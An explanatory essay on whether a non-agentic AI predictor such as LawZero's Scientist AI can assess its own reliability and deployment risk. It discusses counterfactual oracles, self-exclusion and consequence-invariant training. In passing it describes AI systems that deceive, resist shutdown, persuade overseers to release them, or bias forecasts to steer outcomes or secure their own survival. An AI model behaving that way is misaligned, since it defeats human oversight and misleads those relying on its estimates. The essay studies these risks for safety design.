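# Asking a non-agentic AI predictor whether it is reliable and safe

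## The predictor and the two questions put to it

A non-agentic AI predictor only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Like a weather model that gives a 70% chance of rain, it carries out no plans and has no preference about how the world turns out. A weather model answers only one kind of question, but the predictors that some AI safety researchers want to build would take any question that people can put into words, from whether a drug works against a lung disease to whether a program is a security risk.

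Scientist AI is a design for such a system. Its leading author is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded in June 2025, is developing it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose the design as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. They fear that capable agents will deceive people and resist shutdown, and that humans could permanently lose control of them. A predictor could help scientists and also serve as a guardrail, blocking another AI's action when the estimated harm passes a threshold.

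Anyone who uses such a predictor to oversee other AI systems will want to know whether its estimates are reliable and whether switching it on makes a disaster more or less likely. Asking the predictor seems like the quickest way to find out, but people disagree about whether its answers would be of any use.

### How the predictor arrives at a number

The design has two parts. One proposes causal explanations for the data. In the 2025 proposal, a "world model" does this; in later papers, a component called the generator or the Explainer does. The other part is the predictor, written Q. A user supplies a statement y and a context x, meaning other statements to take as given, and Q returns Q(y|x), the estimated probability of y given x. In LawZero's introduction, *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" yields 0.05.

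The standard for such numbers is Bayesian reasoning, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set it out formally. They begin with a prior, P_0, which spreads probability over the causal accounts of the world that the system can express, before it has seen any data. They suggest a prior that gives more weight to accounts with short descriptions. Then comes a dataset D_n of n records. Accounts that made those records likely gain weight and the others lose it, and the result is the posterior:

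P_n(y|x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Suppose a drug regulator asks about a new medicine, compound C, and y is the statement "compound C causes liver failure in more than one patient in 1,000". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only two theories. Under the first, the liver turns C into a poison and two patients in 1,000 suffer liver failure. Under the second, the body clears nearly all of C and only one patient in 10,000 does. The prior favours the second theory by five to one. A trial of 1,000 patients then finds no cases of liver failure. The probability of that outcome is 0.998 to the power 1,000, about 0.135, under the first theory and 0.9999 to the power 1,000, about 0.905, under the second. The outcome is 6.7 times more likely under the second theory, so the odds in its favour rise from 5 to 1 to about 33 to 1, and the probability of y drops from 17% to 3%.

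Nobody can compute this sum over all the theories that a real dataset leaves open, so a neural network, Q, approximates the ideal posterior, P_n. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective (a score for the network's errors) that reaches zero only when Q equals P_n on every query. Any remaining gap between Q and P_n is computational error, which more computation can shrink.

For hard questions, the Explainer proposes a handful of intermediate statements, such as "some patients lack the enzyme that clears C". Q assigns probabilities to these, and the system averages over several such sets to reach its answer. In *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero white paper, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that the Explainer need not be trustworthy, because the neutral estimator evaluates whatever it proposes. This protects better against misleading proposals than against missing ones, because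 an explanation that the Explainer never proposes cannot enter the average.

### Claims and facts in the data

Any large collection of text consists mostly of people's statements, some of which are false. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model, which learns by predicting the next word, would learn to repeat it. The designers of Scientist AI want to rewrite the data before training, a step they call contextualization, so that each record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation contains a direct measurement, a proven theorem or the output of a program that somebody ran. A communication act records that a particular source said something, and when and where they said it. This record can be true even if the statement is false, as with Ptolemy's claim that the Sun goes round the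 Earth.

The manufacturer's leaflet for compound C would thus enter the dataset as "the manufacturer stated in 2025 that compound C is safe for the liver". A patient's enzyme reading would enter as a fact. Whether C is safe for the liver remains a latent variable, a quantity nobody has observed and the system has to infer. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include that variable among its candidate explanations whenever a source has made the claim. Training then forces Q to assign a probability to the claim being true, not only to someone having made it. A thousand copies of the leaflet are evidence mainly about the manufacturer. LawZero's statements that Scientist AI is safe would enter the data the same way, as things LawZero said.

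All this depends on facts about the world dominating the posterior, which Bengio and colleagues expect but label an assumption. They expect it because one fact about the compound can explain a trial report, a doctor's letter and a patient's complaint together, while a theory only about who said what has to explain each separately. They suggest ways to test the assumption, for instance by asking about the same claim in both forms and comparing the answers. They are responding to a fair worry that outside mathematics and the natural sciences, where almost every record is somebody's utterance, a question phrased as a question of fact might still draw an answer about what people tend to say.

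### No goals, no memory, no view of itself

Bengio and colleagues trace most of the danger in current systems to what they call implicit agency, goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They attribute it to two kinds of training. A model that learns by imitating human text may acquire human drives such as self-preservation, and a model that developers then reward for pleasing users learns to choose outputs for their effects. They propose a remedy called consequence-invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward or select a predictor for what its answers bring about in the world. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to make the forecast come true. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed dataset, and any later observations of its answers' effects could enter only the data for a later training run.

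The predictor would also keep no memory between queries. Its output depends only on the current x and y, so it cannot build on its answer to one user when it answers the next. This blocks some long-running schemes but not others, since a harmful pattern could in principle be stored in the network's fixed weights. The authors argue separately that such patterns are very rare among the networks training could produce, and that nothing in training searches for them.

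The 2025 proposal suggested having the predictor forecast as if it did not exist or had no effect on anything, so an election forecast, for example, could not account for its own influence on voters. The 2026 argument instead lets the predictor model the effects of its released answers, provided it treats each answer as set from outside.

### What LawZero has built so far

The 2025 proposal made its argument without equations. In the February 2026 white paper, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The formal argument appeared in mid-2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of 2 July, describes that argument as resting on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee, and the experiments that would check those assumptions as proposals. Contextualization is a central piece, but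 Bengio and colleagues specify only what it must achieve and give no finished algorithm for it.

Before the formal paper came out, an interviewer from 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, asked Bengio whether a rough early version could be trained within months or a year. Bengio said this was exactly the plan, but that the mathematics probably would not apply to the early version because it would not meet all the conditions. The first demonstration he described, which would use smaller models or fine-tune existing ones, is consistent with that caveat. The formal design rules out starting from an existing language model, although its authors think experiments on one could still count as evidence for the approach.

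In the experimental paper on LawZero's research page in late November 2026, researchers disturbed the internal activations of existing open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The models could detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. The page listed no test of a Scientist AI predictor, but it also omitted the formal argument, so it is not a full record of LawZero's work.

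LawZero's resources have grown faster than its results. In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would go towards training and evaluating core components at scale. In September the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), a report in the technology outlet BetaKit. The money will pay for an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. The first demonstration of working products is expected in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026. For now, regulators have no public track record to consult, and the case for trusting the predictor rests on its design.

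### What the regulator wants to know

Suppose a finished predictor has given the regulator its 3% figure for compound C, and the regulator asks whether that figure is trustworthy. "Trustworthy" covers four questions, which can have different answers.

One question is whether Q is close to P_n. Exact Bayesian reasoning might have given 11%, because a genetic trait makes some livers vulnerable and the Explainer never proposed it. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, the predictor fails on a query if Q is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while P_n is more than ρ away from that same end, where ρ is a small number. If ρ is 0.1, an answer of 3% fails when the ideal posterior is 11% but passes when it is 8%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, assuming that Q converges on P_n over the questions users are likely to ask. Any predictor with finite training may still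 be overconfident on some unusual questions.

Is P_n close to the truth? Even if it is computed perfectly, P_n can be wrong when the evidence is poor. If every trial enrolled only healthy young adults, P_n itself might be 3% for a drug that destroys the liver of one patient in 200. The same can happen when none of the theories under consideration is true, which statisticians call misspecification. Bengio and colleagues exclude misspecification from their formal results by requiring that the system can express at least one correct causal model. They defend this requirement by arguing that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model, but that concerns only what the system can state in principle. They grant that a bad prior or too little data can still make P_n wrong, and in that case more computation brings Q closer to a wrong number.

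To check whether the forecasts are calibrated, the regulator has to look beyond compound C. A predictor is calibrated if, of all the statements to which it gives probability p, a share p turns out true. For example, about 30 out of every 1,000 statements rated at 3% should be true. A single answer cannot pass or fail this test, since C either crosses the threshold or does not. Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. If 3% of new medicines damage the liver at the rate in question, a system that answers 3% for every medicine is perfectly calibrated, but its answers do not help the regulator tell one medicine from another.

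An answer is non-strategic if the prior, the available theories and the data determine it, and the effects of giving it play no part. A system that rates C at 3% because that figure keeps C on the market is being strategic, even if the figure is correct. Such a system could be well calibrated over 10,000 routine medicines and still distort its estimate for the one that mattered, so a good record is weak evidence that a system is non-strategic. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic. They note that an honest predictor can still be wrong, so a regulator cannot conclude that C is safe just because the predictor is honest.

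Then there is the regulator's other question, whether deploying the system would raise the risk of catastrophe. That is a fifth question, and a causal one. It compares two courses of action:

P(catastrophe | do(deploy)) and P(catastrophe | do(withhold))

The notation do(...) stands for an intervention, in which we set a variable from outside and ask what would follow. Comparing places that use the predictor with places that do not would give the wrong answer. If institutions mostly install it when they already face dangerous AI agents, disasters may be more common where it runs even though it prevents some of them.

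Good answers to the four questions about trust do not settle this one. In an example from LawZero's introduction, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, and nothing in the example suggests that the estimate is wrong. But the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing the figure leads to harm, given what the user might do with it, so the system withholds it. Conversely, a badly mistaken estimate of 3% for compound C hurts nobody if the regulator orders monthly liver tests regardless.

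The formal safety result is also narrower than the regulator's question. It bounds the chance that training produces a predictor whose own misalignment would push the probability of a harmful event past a set threshold, even with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues measure that harm by P_n rather than by the unknown truth. They leave out deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, agents that others build on top of the predictor, and the interaction of several predictors, each of which could affect whether deployment is wise.

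Researchers could take three positions on asking the predictor these questions. The first is not to ask, which means leaving the predictor out of the world it reasons about and accepting that it then cannot give useful answers about its own deployment. The second is to ask only if training gave the predictor no incentive to favor a particular answer, and to let it treat its answers as events with effects and report how reliable its figures are. The third is to rely on outside evidence, such as scored forecasts and inspection by people who do not depend on the predictor, and to give its answers about itself no weight until such evidence supports them.

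## The view that the predictor should be left out of its own world

Self-exclusion means keeping the predictor, or the effects of its answers, out of the world it reasons about. The case for it starts from the fact that some forecasts change the outcome they predict. Suppose the regulator plans to publish the predictor's probability for the statement "the manufacturer will withdraw compound C within a year". If the published figure is 90%, investors leave, money for further trials runs out, and the manufacturer very probably withdraws the drug. If the figure is 10%, investors stay and the manufacturer does not withdraw it. Either figure would look accurate once published, and the evidence about C does not determine which one the predictor should give.

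In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues treat that freedom as a danger. If a question has several correct answers, something other than the evidence must determine which one the predictor gives, and that could be a hidden goal. They therefore want every query to have exactly one correct answer. For compound C, the predictor can be asked about a world in which nobody acts on its forecast. The facts about the drug, the company and its investors then determine a single probability of withdrawal.

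Bengio and colleagues' simplest advice is "not to include any reference to the AI itself in the query". The predictor keeps no memory between queries, but a hidden agent could still work out its situation from clues in the wording. A question about "the AI system now reading this" contains many more such clues than one about liver enzymes. If users cannot avoid mentioning the AI, they should stipulate that its output has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it at once. When the predictor helps to design experiments, users should treat its computations as external to the hypothetical world. Otherwise, the plan that reduces uncertainty fastest might involve tampering with the instruments or the AI's own code. Bengio and colleagues require these premises to be consistent, but not necessarily true.

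### Two earlier designs

The 2025 proposal borrows from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), in which an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants reward, and at least one of its possible outputs would persuade people to release it, after which it could give itself the maximum reward.

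Their remedy, the counterfactual oracle, earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability an erasure event, E, occurs. The answer then goes only to an automated system, which waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer against it. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with zero reward, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

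F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E equals 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 if it does not. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula (such as minus the squared error) whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle maximises its reward by answering with E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers does not increase its reward, since they only see answers that carry no reward.

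Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed profit. If the public saw it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a fixed profit of 6 units and a forecast of 6, publication raised the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but stayed well above zero on the published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but the network learned only from hidden forecasts, so its training didn't push it towards that number.

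Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety, proposed a more radical exclusion in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). His system would build a model of the world that does not mark the system, or anything it causes, as special. If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from the news that an AI project uses that supercomputer, but it will not conclude that the project is "me". To find a cure for cancer, a user would have the system search for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. People would then try the therapy it describes.

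This becomes harder once the system has succeeded. After newspapers report the cure, the scientists in Mexico and their oracle may be the most likely source of a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The system would then have to predict its own output without recognising it as its own. It cannot simulate itself exactly, because each simulation would have to contain another, so it would use a rough model built from public information. Byrnes suggests asking for a cure found by a group with no access to any AI oracle.

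Byrnes's design requires the system to be ignorant of itself, but Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle may know exactly what it is, because using that knowledge would not increase its reward. Bengio and colleagues' stipulation is a premise, and a predictor can work out what follows from it even while rating it as almost certainly false.

### What such a predictor returns when asked about itself

The regulator might still ask whether the predictor that produced the 3% figure for compound C is reliable, and whether deploying it would raise the risk of catastrophe. The answer depends on how the designers left the predictor out of its own world.

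The query may contain a premise that the data rule out. Imagine that every query carries the premise that no such predictor has ever existed, while the dataset includes test logs from a prototype. A conditional probability is a ratio:

P(y | x) = P(y and x) / P(x)

If the premise x has probability zero, so does "y and x", and the probability of y given x is 0/0. Bengio and colleagues point out that any answer then satisfies the training objective, whether 2% or 95%. They compare this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. Self-exclusion was supposed to remove the predictor's freedom to choose an answer, but that freedom returns if the premise that excludes the predictor has probability zero.

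A very improbable premise is also a problem, because a tiny error can badly distort the answer. Suppose x has a probability of one in a billion and the correct probability of y given x is 20%, so that "y and x" has a probability of 0.2 in a billion. Overestimating that last figure by 0.5 in a billion would raise the answer to 70%. Bengio and colleagues recommend that a guardrail reject queries with impossible or extremely improbable premises, especially where harm could result. This is sensible, but it leaves the regulator without a self-assessment from the predictor.

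A system built to Byrnes's design would treat the question as being about some other system. It would search its model of the world for something that fits the description, and it might settle on a prototype, a competitor's product or the design in LawZero's papers. A Scientist AI that worked this way would at best find plans and predecessors, not the finished system, because its developers fix the dataset before they train the network.

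Such an answer can still be useful, as a well-read outsider's opinion can. If three prototypes were overconfident about drugs, that counts against the fourth version. Byrnes was willing to use his oracle this way, and imagined holding a giant mirror up to it and asking how scientists might improve this type of system. But the answer isn't based on inspecting the network that produces it, so it stays favourable if the prototypes were sound but the latest training run went wrong.

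The stipulation that answers have no influence produces the most misleading result, because the number is well defined and may even be correct. Suppose the risk of catastrophe over the next decade is 1% if nobody deploys the predictor and 3% if somebody does, and that the whole increase comes from people acting on its answers. This does not require malice. Byrnes describes a scenario in which the oracle proposes a cancer therapy and leaves out, as an irrelevant detail, that the therapy starts a plague. The regulator asks for both risks under the stipulation and gets:

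P(catastrophe | do(deploy), answers have no influence) = 1%

P(catastrophe | do(withhold), answers have no influence) = 1%

The reported increase is zero, and it would still be zero if deployment really raised the risk to 40%, because nobody in the stipulated world ever tries the therapy. The stipulation also excludes harm from misuse. Fornasiere and colleagues say that access to Scientist AI will need restricting because of misuse, but a poisoner who depends on the predictor's advice gets none in a world where its answers have no effect. Benefits are excluded too. If the predictor would cut the risk from 3% to 1% by blocking dangerous AI agents, both figures under the stipulation would be 3%, and the reported change would again be zero. The predictor makes no mistake in any of these cases, but a regulator would be wrong to treat the zero as an assessment of deployment.

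The predictor's estimate still includes harms that don't come from its answers. Thieves could copy the network's weights and retrain them. Bengio and colleagues themselves mention that hostile actors might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent. A rival developer might cut its safety testing to catch up, or an agency might dismiss its human reviewers on the day it installs the system. If such harms add 0.2 percentage points to the 2 points from the answers, deployment raises the risk by 2.2 points, but the predictor's estimate is a rise of only 0.2, one eleventh of the true figure. Readers would find an estimate of zero easier to discount than this small positive number, which looks like the result of an investigation.

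What the stipulation excludes depends on its exact wording. If only the answers are deleted, the theft remains. The 2025 proposal also suggests a world in which the AI "either does not exist or does not affect the rest of the world". If the AI has no effect of any kind, the theft is excluded too. If it does not exist, nobody can deploy it, so the query contradicts itself and again gives 0/0.

The regulator could make a weaker stipulation, that only this one self-assessment has no influence. The predictor's thousands of other answers would still have their effects, so the two risks could differ. But to estimate those risks, the predictor would have to forecast what it will tell other users and how they will react, which is the kind of reasoning self-exclusion is meant to avoid.

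The supplement that Bengio and colleagues propose has the same limit. They suggest running a second instance of the AI to judge whether showing people the first instance's answer would cause harm. This can work for a single answer, because the second instance can read the finished text and ignore only its own verdict. But to judge deployment as a whole, it would have to predict years of unwritten answers from a network identical to itself.

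Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of a related problem. If people respond to an erasure by putting the same question to another oracle, the first oracle can predict this, and its answer then describes a world in which people read the other oracle's forecast. Users who want a value unaffected by any forecast need E(F | E₁, E₂), the expectation given that both answers are erased. With many predictors in use, the condition would have to cover all of them.

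### Whether the price is fair

Defenders of self-exclusion can accept all of this and still think the exclusion is worthwhile. The regulator wants to know what compound C does to livers, and that does not depend on the predictor's forecast. People can judge the predictor's reliability by other means, such as comparing its past answers with what happened, so they lose little if its answers about itself are meaningless.

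Leaving the predictor out is also less of a drawback than it seems on questions where people's reactions matter. The regulator can write the reaction into the question and ask how many patients would suffer liver failure if it approved C for all adults, then ask the same about approval for hospital use only. Each question already fixes the decision, so it makes no difference whether the forecast would have persuaded anyone. This doesn't work for deployment, because the decision to be fixed there is the release of the answers, and the stipulation cancels their effect.

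Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who question an oracle intend to read its answer. An answer that assumes they won't therefore describes the wrong world if the outcome depends on what they come to believe. He is right about the withdrawal of compound C, and the example of the 26 companies shows how large the error can be, but his objection does not apply to the drug's toxicity. Heitzig adds that a counterfactual design has to set self-referential questions aside, which its defenders would say is what they intended.

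LawZero's own researchers have become less comfortable with leaving the predictor out of its own world. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that an estimator that ignores its influence on the world "risks systematic error", but that one that accounts for this influence may acquire an incentive to use it. Bengio and colleagues, in their later formal argument, still cite earlier work on disconnecting an oracle from the world as an inspiration, but they let the predictor model the effects of its answers as interventions, written do(...).

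A different objection, raised by a commenter on Byrnes's post, is that a capable predictor may develop a self-model whatever its designers intend. The commenter argued that representing itself as something that affects the world often helps a system predict the world, so training for accuracy could produce a self-model, and that nobody knows how to tell in advance whether it will. The same commenter thought that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe if anyone could build one. Byrnes had given two examples of systems that would obviously lack a self-model: any program that computes a fixed output from its input, and an idealised Bayesian predictor with unlimited computing power. He withdrew the first and conceded that the second was not obvious. In August 2019 he replaced the post with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, to which he later added a note that he was no longer excited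 about the direction.

Another commenter denied that any real boundary separates a program from its surroundings, and cited work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of that field, one obstacle to good reasoning is that such an agent has to treat itself as one more physical object, whose parts can be altered and can work against each other. Scientist AI would have plenty of material for reasoning about itself, since its data would presumably include LawZero's papers and the press coverage.

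This objection is serious for Byrnes and much less so for the other two designs. A voter who knows she will vote can still work out who would win if she stayed at home, and a predictor that has identified itself could reason from a false premise in the same way. But its designers can no longer be sure that it will. If training has given it a goal, a predictor that can tell where its answers go might disregard the premise. The protection then has to come from training, either through a reward given only for unread answers or through the rule that nothing in training may depend on an answer's effects.

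The counterfactual oracle's reward works only for questions that an automated system can score after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that asking whether a medical treatment will work yields useful information only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. Nobody could responsibly run the corresponding test to see whether the oracle would cause a catastrophe. So the oracle would have no incentive to be right about its own danger even if the erasure didn't remove the effects of its answers.

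Critics also doubt that predicting and acting are separate activities. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) argues that if developers score an oracle on its accuracy, it gains an incentive to steer events so that the world becomes easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues grant that even an AI that only answers questions can count as an agent acting through its users. Where self-exclusion works, it removes the incentive to steer, but the predictor's answers still affect the world.

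A system also doesn't need a self-model for those effects to favour it. A commenter on Byrnes's post recalled a program that won a competition by taking so much memory that its rivals didn't have enough, although it had no information about them. Byrnes replied that in such cases, a system that stumbles on a useful trick is much easier to control than one that plans it. That seems right for a single system, but it is less reassuring when people choose among many. Another commenter observed that if some prediction projects happen to be biased in ways that help them survive, biased projects will make up a growing share of the older ones, even if nobody plans it. A regulator would create this kind of selection by licensing whichever predictor reported the smallest increase in catastrophe risk, because a predictor that always reported zero would beat every rival that reported an increase.

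## The view that the predictor can be asked about its own answers

Self-exclusion keeps the predictor from reasoning about the effects of its answers. In their 2026 formal argument, Bengio and colleagues allow this reasoning and instead restrict how the predictor is trained. They see danger in a training process that selects predictors for the effects of their answers, but not in a predictor that forecasts those effects. If they are right, the regulator can ask the predictor how far to trust the 3% figure for compound C and whether releasing that figure would do harm.

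### A released answer as an event in the world

People can react to a number that Q computes only if somebody releases it. Bengio and colleagues write the released number as Q̃(y|x) and make it a variable in the causal model, like the weather or a share price. It can differ from Q(y|x) because the code around the predictor, which they call the scaffold, may withhold the number, in which case the variable takes the value "no prediction".

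Every question creates a variable for its released answer, and people can ask about that variable too, which creates further variables. The language in which people put questions therefore has levels. The lowest level holds ordinary statements, such as "compound C causes liver failure in more than one patient in 1,000". The next adds statements about the released answers to questions from the lowest level, and so on. Each released answer is a binary number of fixed length, so each digit corresponds to a statement that is true or false. A statement about a released answer refers only to levels below its own, so it can never refer to the released answer to a question about itself.

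Suppose the regulator wants to know what would happen if it published a 90% chance that the manufacturer will withdraw C. It puts this query:

Q(withdrawal | x, do(Q̃(withdrawal | x) = 90%))

The do(...) matters because seeing a number and setting it have different implications. An outsider who reads that a well-informed predictor has released 90% will infer that the evidence about the manufacturer looks bad. If somebody sets the number by hand, it gives no information about that evidence and matters only through its effects on investors.

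Bengio and colleagues enforce this by dividing the variables into past and future. The past contains the dataset and everything that could have caused a record in it, including lasting facts such as C's toxicity, which shaped the trial results. All released answers belong to the future, and setting one can change only the probabilities of future variables. If the regulator sets the published toxicity figure to 60% instead of 3%, the probability that hospitals prescribe C changes, but the probability that C damages livers does not. Without this rule, the predictor could count its own output as new evidence for that output.

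The dataset predates any answers the finished predictor releases, so the predictor has to learn about the effects of those answers in another way. The authors require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable. For instance, investors would react to the predictor's forecast through the same mechanism as they did to analysts' warnings. The authors also suggest training the predictor on do(...) questions drawn from fragments of causal models, and setting up toy situations in which a forecast influences the outcome and adding the results to the dataset.

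For a drug forecast this seems reasonable, since credit ratings and analysts' reports have moved markets for decades. It is more doubtful for a system that thousands of agencies consult at once and trust above any human expert, because the record contains little like it. Where a suitable past mechanism exists, Q still has to identify it. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues called evaluating such counterfactuals accurately an open problem. The later argument requires training to achieve this but does not give a complete method. The evaluations are also hard to check, because people release only one figure for each question and never observe what would have happened if they had released a different one.

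### Who chooses between forecasts that come true

When a forecast affects its own subject, Bengio and colleagues want the released number to survive its own release. They call this the performative prediction consistency constraint:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y|x) = q))

Several forecasts may each be accurate if published. Suppose that publishing a 10% chance of withdrawal leads to a 10% chance, publishing 50% leads to 50%, and publishing 90% leads to 90%, while figures in between push the outcome towards one end or the other. The scaffold then has three consistent forecasts to choose from. In other cases, no forecast is consistent. If the government rescues any drug with a published figure of 50% or more, the chance of withdrawal might be 20% after a rescue and 80% without one. No published figure would then match the resulting chance, so the scaffold can only release the one with the smallest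 error, here about 30 points.

This freedom to choose was a reason for self-exclusion in the 2025 proposal. The newer design takes the choice away from the predictor. The prior and the data determine one probability of withdrawal for each candidate figure, and the scaffold picks among the candidates by rules that people can read.

LawZero's researchers have proposed more than one such rule. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the forecast that commits least about the future. Under the formal argument, the scaffold may also prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, if the criterion is explicit and somebody audits it. The harm rule is probably more useful, but a scaffold that publishes 10% because patients do better with C on the market has helped to keep it there. The system as a whole then pursues a goal, even though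 Q does not. The researchers accept this because they want to move any agency into code where a regulator can find it and object to it.

### Keeping the effects out of training

If the predictor models the effects of its answers, the design's safety depends on training never rewarding those effects. In Bengio (2025), *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk given that November, this rule covers anticipated effects as well as actual ones. For example, a network might bias its forecasts to get engineers to give it more computing power, which would lower its future errors. Training must not favour such a network, whether the engineers actually respond or its world model only predicts that they will.

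The formal argument applies the rule to the training objective, the way the network updates its weights and the choice among saved versions. Developers can most easily break it by accident when they choose among versions. Suppose they release two versions of Q for a year, and version A's forecasts come true more often than version B's. The developers might keep A as ordinary quality control, even though A may have scored better because its forecasts influenced investors. Repeated selection of this kind would favour forecasts that make themselves true. A regulator that renewed licences based on the accuracy of published forecasts would create the same pressure. It could avoid this by scoring forecasts that cannot influence the outcome, such as whether C is toxic.

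Bengio and colleagues also sketch a way to keep the effects out of the weight updates. They split the objective into one part that fits the network's beliefs about the past to the dataset and another that applies those beliefs to questions about the future. A stop-gradient between the two parts prevents errors on future questions from changing the beliefs about the past. This keeps the network from adopting a theory of livers on the basis of what that theory would lead people to do. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this construction meets their formal condition.

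That condition is a symmetry. It concerns rearrangements of possible futures that leave the past alone and preserve every prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such rearrangement, it treats each predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike. The paper's example is a number that starts at zero and moves up or down one step at a time, with the released forecast shifting the odds of each step. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number to +40, because any pull towards +40 on one side is matched by an equal pull towards −40 on the other. It can still hold the number at zero, since the mirror image of zero is zero.

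The authors acknowledge this gap. They require symmetry of the training process, not of every network it produces, because a half-trained network makes lopsided errors. They also say the property is hard to certify from a system's answers alone. A regulator who wanted to confirm that training gave Q no stake in what happens to compound C would therefore have to inspect the training code rather than just question Q.

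### Asking how reliable the 3% figure is

Nobody can say for certain whether compound C causes liver failure in more than one patient in 1,000. "The ideal posterior for that statement is below 5%" is a different kind of claim. The prior and the dataset determine P_n, so the claim is true or false as a matter of mathematics, even if nobody has done the calculation. Bengio and colleagues make this point in a remark in their formal argument. For any threshold b, they treat

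P_n(y|x) < b

as a determinate statement that the predictor can assess like any other. This works even when y concerns something that nobody could observe, such as the manufacturer's intentions.

In his talk, Bengio applied the same step to future harm. Even when it is uncertain whether something bad will happen, there is a definite answer to whether its probability under the ideal posterior lies between 90% and 95%, and a system with enough computation could find it. He saw this as a reason to train the predictor to give accurate confidence intervals.

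An ideal reasoner would assign 0 or 1 to "P_n is below 5%", except in the borderline case where P_n is exactly 5%. Q will usually return something in between, because its computation is limited. The regulator can therefore build an interval from a few questions. Suppose Q assigns a probability of 5% to "P_n is below 2%" and 95% to "P_n is below 4%". Q then assigns a 90% probability to the ideal posterior P_n being between 2% and 4%.

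If the regulator already has a bound on the computational error, it can get an interval for the ideal posterior P_n directly. Bengio and colleagues show that when Q is within δ of P_n, a decision about P_n can be based on Q with a safety margin of δ. With Q at 3% and an error of at most one percentage point, P_n lies between 2% and 4%. A regulator that orders monthly liver tests whenever P_n exceeds 5% can skip them. If its limit is 3.5%, P_n could be above or below it, and the regulator should either run more computation or order the tests anyway.

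The bound also fails on some queries of the relevant kind, although it holds for most. If it fails on 1% of queries and the regulator rates 2,000 medicines, about 20 ratings lie outside their margins, and the regulator cannot tell from the bound which ones.

#### What the interval measures

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues called this kind of doubt "computational uncertainty". It shrinks when the network trains longer, on more examples generated from its own world model, or spends longer on the question, whereas ordinary uncertainty about a drug shrinks when more patients join a trial. If Q returns 30% with an interval from 5% to 70%, more computation may help the regulator. If the interval runs from 29% to 31%, the remaining doubt is about the drug, and the regulator needs a trial.

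The developers could also use the interval to decide when the system should return no answer. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described a predictor that estimates how reliable its own answers are, so that it can reject a question when the answer would be unreliable. Under the 2025 proposal, the system could also reason for longer, generating explanations and arguments chosen to reduce the uncertainty of its first, intuitive estimate before answering again.

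The interval does not measure misspecification. With unlimited computation, it would shrink to a single point, 3%, even if every theory under consideration were false.

#### Where the error bound comes from

The example assumed the figure of one percentage point. In practice somebody has to establish it, and the formal argument does not explain how. The argument assumes that Q converges on P_n but does not give the rate of convergence or the size of the gap when the regulator asks. The authors leave the measurement of computational uncertainty to future work, and they list an explicit estimator of the error in the guardrail's risk estimates among the next engineering steps.

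The 2025 proposal refers to existing methods for estimating a predictor's errors and cites an introduction to conformal prediction. In that method, developers set aside questions with known answers, measure the predictor's errors on them and choose a margin wide enough to cover, say, 95% of those errors. The margin then covers the predictor's errors on about 95% of new questions, provided they resemble the ones set aside. Measuring computational error this way would require exact values of P_n as the known answers. These are available for small problems, such as the one with two theories and a trial of 1,000 patients, but not for the full dataset behind a real drug, where errors may well be larger because there are more theories to miss.

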